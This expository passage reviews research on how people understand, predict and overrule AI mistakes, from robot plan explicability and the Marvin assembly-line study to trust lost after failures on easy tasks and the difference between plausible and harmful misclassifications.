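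In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) assume that people understand a plan by labelling each action with a task, such as "fetching the cup" for a movement towards the cupboard. They trained a statistical model on examples of such labels, then used it to label new plans and score how easily people would understand them.

Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016), in *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define an explicable plan as one that reaches the goal and minimises

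$$c(\pi) + \delta(\pi, \pi_h)$$

where $c(\pi)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$, $\pi_h$ is the plan a person expects and $\delta$ measures how different the two are. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 10 and differs from the expected one by 6, while another costs 12 and differs by 1. The totals are 16 and 13, so the robot carries out the second plan and pays 2 extra to be understood.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, distinguishes explicable behaviour from predictable behaviour. A robot's behaviour is explicable if it matches any plan a person expects, and predictable if its actions so far leave few possible ways to continue. If a person would accept either of two corridors as a route to the kitchen, both routes are explicable, but the person can't tell in advance which one the robot will take. Similarly, a user may find it reasonable that a classifier calls some dogs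 wolves without knowing which dogs it will mislabel.

The comparison between robots and classifiers is limited in two ways. A robot that takes the expected route still reaches the kitchen and loses only time or energy, but a wrong label is still wrong when people find it reasonable. A planner can also compare two plans before choosing one, whereas a classifier can't identify which of its answers are mistakes. Training it to make reasonable mistakes therefore affects its other answers too, which can lower its accuracy.

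### Learning when to overrule a system

A user who can foresee a system's mistakes can tell when to overrule it. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how people learn to do this. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI system called Marvin said whether each one was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

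The researchers decided in advance which objects Marvin would get wrong, for example all small circles. Workers couldn't judge the objects themselves because the rule for what counted as defective was random, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

On average, the workers learned when to overrule Marvin. One worker played a version in which Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, she started to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She then learned to overrule those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

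Simple failure patterns were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider.

Bansal and colleagues also made the pattern less reliable. The table shows how often Marvin was wrong on objects that fitted the pattern and on all others. The payoffs give the average gain from accepting its answer in each case:

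| Wrong when the pattern fits | Wrong otherwise | Gain from accepting when it fits | Gain from accepting otherwise | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | rose over time |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | rose over time |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | rose over time |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | stayed near 50% |

Workers found it very hard to learn the pattern once Marvin also made mistakes outside it. The payoffs may partly explain this. In the last row, accepting an answer outside the pattern earns only 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to learn when accepting was safe. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out careless players. This probably removed some people who tried but never found the pattern, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

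The experiment varied only how easily people could foresee mistakes, because an answer about a random rule can't be plausible or absurd. The hierarchical methods in the earlier sections instead change which wrong label an image gets, and may leave the set of misclassified images as irregular as before. They could even make that set harder to learn. Suppose a classifier gives absurd labels to photographs taken at night, and retraining replaces these mistakes with mild ones scattered over all pictures of dogs. The mistakes become less severe on average, but the user loses the simple rule of checking night photographs.

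Another user study, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), found that people can prevent some of an AI's failures instead of switching it off. The researchers made AI players in a battle game fail under specific conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who understood this condition could prevent the failure by using their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one. Bansal and colleagues similarly argue that a very small loss in accuracy can be worthwhile if it makes the errors easier to learn.

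Developers can also tell users where a system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which participants read such descriptions, including ones about common failures on a particular group of inputs. The descriptions could improve how well people and AI performed together, but they had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and whether people could correct them. For example, a user who can't tell two kinds of sandpiper apart gains little from learning that a classifier confuses them.

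### Updates that break what users have learned

Retraining a classifier can make it more accurate and still harm the people who use it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits users' previous experience with the system. They measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right.

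Suppose the old version classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and a user has learned exactly which ones. With the payoffs from the assembly-line game, the user accepts those 800 answers and earns 3,200 cents. An update then raises accuracy from 80% to 85% but gets 40 of those 800 images wrong, so compatibility is 95%. If the user keeps accepting answers on the same 800 images, they earn 4 cents on each of 760 and lose 16 cents on each of the other 40. Their total falls by a quarter, to 2,400 cents, until they learn the new pattern of mistakes.

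Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose penalising new errors during retraining, with a setting that controls how much accuracy the developer gives up for compatibility.

Replacing a standard classifier with one trained to make milder mistakes is also an update, so it can introduce errors on images the old classifier got right. Accuracy and mean severity don't show how many, because both can improve even when there are new errors. Changing only the decision rule is safer in this respect. If the penalties for mistakes are based on a tree of classes, conditional risk minimisation never changes an answer to which the network gives a probability above 0.5, so users can still rely on those answers as before.

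### Trust lost through failures at easy tasks

People tend to assume that an AI system finds the same things hard as they do. In a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid that missed some of them. According to Müller's summary of the result in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people distrust such systems and underestimate their reliability when they fail on images that look easy.

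Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain why this inference makes sense when judging people. Suppose someone is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled people fail an easy task 1% of the time and unskilled people 20%. On a hard task, the figures are 40% and 80%. The chance that the person is skilled drops from 50% to about 5% after one failure on the easy task (0.01/0.21), but only to 33% after one failure on the hard task (0.40/1.20). The same reasoning misleads if tasks that are easy for people aren't especially easy for the machine.

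They tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success had no measurable relation to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected one. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimate of another person's chance of success was 6.5 points lower, and their estimate of ChatGPT's chance was 3.2 points lower. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

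In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or the AI and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Of the 59 participants whose AI had a name and was presented in a human-like way, 55% chose this policy at the end and 34% chose the AI for everything. Of the 58 whose AI was presented as a neutral "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Expecting a machine to fail as people do can therefore lead users to trust it too much as well as too little.

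Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment that comes closer to comparing plausible and absurd mistakes. It used a chatbot called Dewey, which answers questions about pregnancy and parenting and sometimes misunderstands them. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install a car seat is useless but understandable, while advice on the best brand of baby food is just strange. The researchers collected pairs of real answers to the same question that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed current and expecting parents one answer from each pair:

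| | Reasonable errors (451 people) | Unreasonable errors (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot afterwards | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell 75% more after unreasonable errors than after reasonable ones. The parents probably lost out as a result, because Dewey's answers are mostly very useful and the strange errors didn't mean Dewey was worse overall. The figures for later use are less certain because they represent only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

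Müller's study used images, but the errors were missed people rather than wrong labels. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants watched 48 short sequences of people near railway tracks, with red ellipses marking everyone a simulated AI had detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI marked everybody, 66.2 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight.

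The obvious misses lowered ratings further, but most of the drop came from making any mistake. The average rating was only about 70 even when the missed people were barely visible. A classifier that makes milder mistakes might therefore recover only a small part of the trust lost to its mistakes.

### Plausible mistakes may be harder to catch

Anyone who looks at a picture of a dog labelled "airplane" will notice the mistake, but they may well accept "wolf". If a person checks the labels, making mistakes more plausible could leave more of them uncorrected.

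Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes, half of them absurd, and that the user overlooks 5% of the absurd ones and 60% of the plausible ones. About 33 mistakes get through. If retraining turns 30 of the absurd mistakes into plausible ones, 49 get through, even though accuracy is unchanged and mean severity has fallen. Write $u$ for the share of mistakes the user overlooks and $h$ for the harm an overlooked mistake does. The change reduces total harm only if

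$$u_{\text{plausible}} \, h_{\text{plausible}} < u_{\text{absurd}} \, h_{\text{absurd}}$$

With these numbers, the change helps only if an overlooked absurd mistake is more than 12 times as harmful as an overlooked plausible one. If nobody checks the labels, as in a self-driving car, both values of $u$ are 1, and the change helps whenever the plausible mistake is less harmful than the absurd one.

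There is some evidence that people accept plausible mistakes. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), people accepted or rejected a classifier's labels for ImageNet pictures. Most of the pictures they misjudged showed carnivores such as dogs, wolves, cats and lions, which are easy to confuse with one another. But more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, so carnivores would make up a large share of any sample. The wrong decisions also include cases where people rejected correct labels.

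The digit experiment by Ross and Doshi-Velez suggests the same thing. Gradient regularisation made a network's mistakes on attacked digits more reasonable, but people who labelled the digits themselves also chose the attacker's label more often. They would presumably have accepted the wrong label if they had been checking the network's answers.

Obvious mistakes can also make users more careful. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people who supervised a technical process with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures had a stronger effect than its correct advice on people's trust, complacency and tendency to follow the aid without checking. A plausible mistake that nobody notices can't have this effect, so users may keep trusting the system more than they should.

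Whether users should lose trust in a system depends on how reliable it is. Parents who gave up on Dewey after a strange answer missed out on mostly good advice, but someone who stops relying on a poor classifier after seeing it label a dog as an airplane has learned something useful. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by measuring trust alone. Müller cites a 2025 study by Huegli and others in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust in it.

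A direct test would use two classifiers that mislabel the same images, one with plausible labels and the other with absurd ones. People would accept or correct each answer, and the researchers would compare the accuracy of the final labels. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so the balance between lost trust and overlooked mistakes is still largely guesswork.

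### Surprise and harm are different

A mistake can seem odd and still do no harm. One of Olmo and colleagues' networks labelled a picture of a kangaroo as a bottle. They point out that this could be dangerous in a self-driving car in Australia, because the car might not stop. If the network had called the kangaroo a boy, people who didn't know what the label was for might have found it inexplicable, but the car would still have stopped. They conclude that penalties for surprise may not match the penalties a particular task needs, in which case general sources such as WordNet are a poor choice.

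In other tasks, unsurprising mistakes are the harmful ones. In *How wrong is wrong?*, Manning, Pless and Szajnfarber point out that when a system has to tell friend from foe, confusing two kinds of fighter aircraft is very different from confusing a fighter with a passenger plane. Fighters and passenger planes are both airplanes, so a general class hierarchy might treat confusing them as a fairly mild mistake.

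Their own experiment shows how hard it is to find a suitable distance, even without considering harm. They classified 120 dog breeds and measured mistakes by the genetic distance between breeds. Some breeds that look very similar are only distantly related, so confusing them is understandable but gets a bad score. Adding genetic distance to the loss of a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy by 3% and lowered the average distance of its mistakes only from 0.3067 to 0.3057, which could easily be chance.

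People don't keep surprise and harm apart either. Müller told participants that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people. Their ratings still depended more on where the missed person was than on anything else she varied:

| Position of the missed person | Hard to see | In plain sight |
|---|---|---|
| in the train's path, close to the train | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| outside its path, close to the train | 68.6 | 63.7 |

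Missing someone in the train's path lowered the average rating far more than missing someone in plain sight. The scenes also differed in other ways, so the small differences between the two columns mean little. But the result suggests that when surveys ask how reasonable a mistake is, participants may partly be rating its consequences.

Confusing two categories that are close in a taxonomy can still do serious harm. In 2015, Google Photos labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Humans and gorillas belong to the same biological family, so on a biological tree this is one of the mildest ways to misclassify a person. But it is gravely offensive, because racists have long compared Black people to apes. Olmo and colleagues mention this kind of mistake as an example of the social harm a classifier can do. They cite an article by Vincent whose title says Google "fixed" the algorithm by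 removing gorillas from its image-labelling technology.

Removing the label "gorilla" guarantees that the program will never apply it to a person, but the program can then never label a gorilla correctly. With 1,000 equally common classes, the removal lowers top-1 accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the average barely reflects this failure.

A decision rule based on expected harm could keep the label "gorilla" but require very strong evidence before applying it. If calling a person a gorilla counts as 1,000 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the rule selects "gorilla" only when the probability of "person" is below 1 in 1,001. This requires probabilities near zero to be accurate, and deep networks tend to be overconfident. If the network gave "person" a probability of 1 in 10,000 on a photograph of a person, the rule would still select "gorilla".
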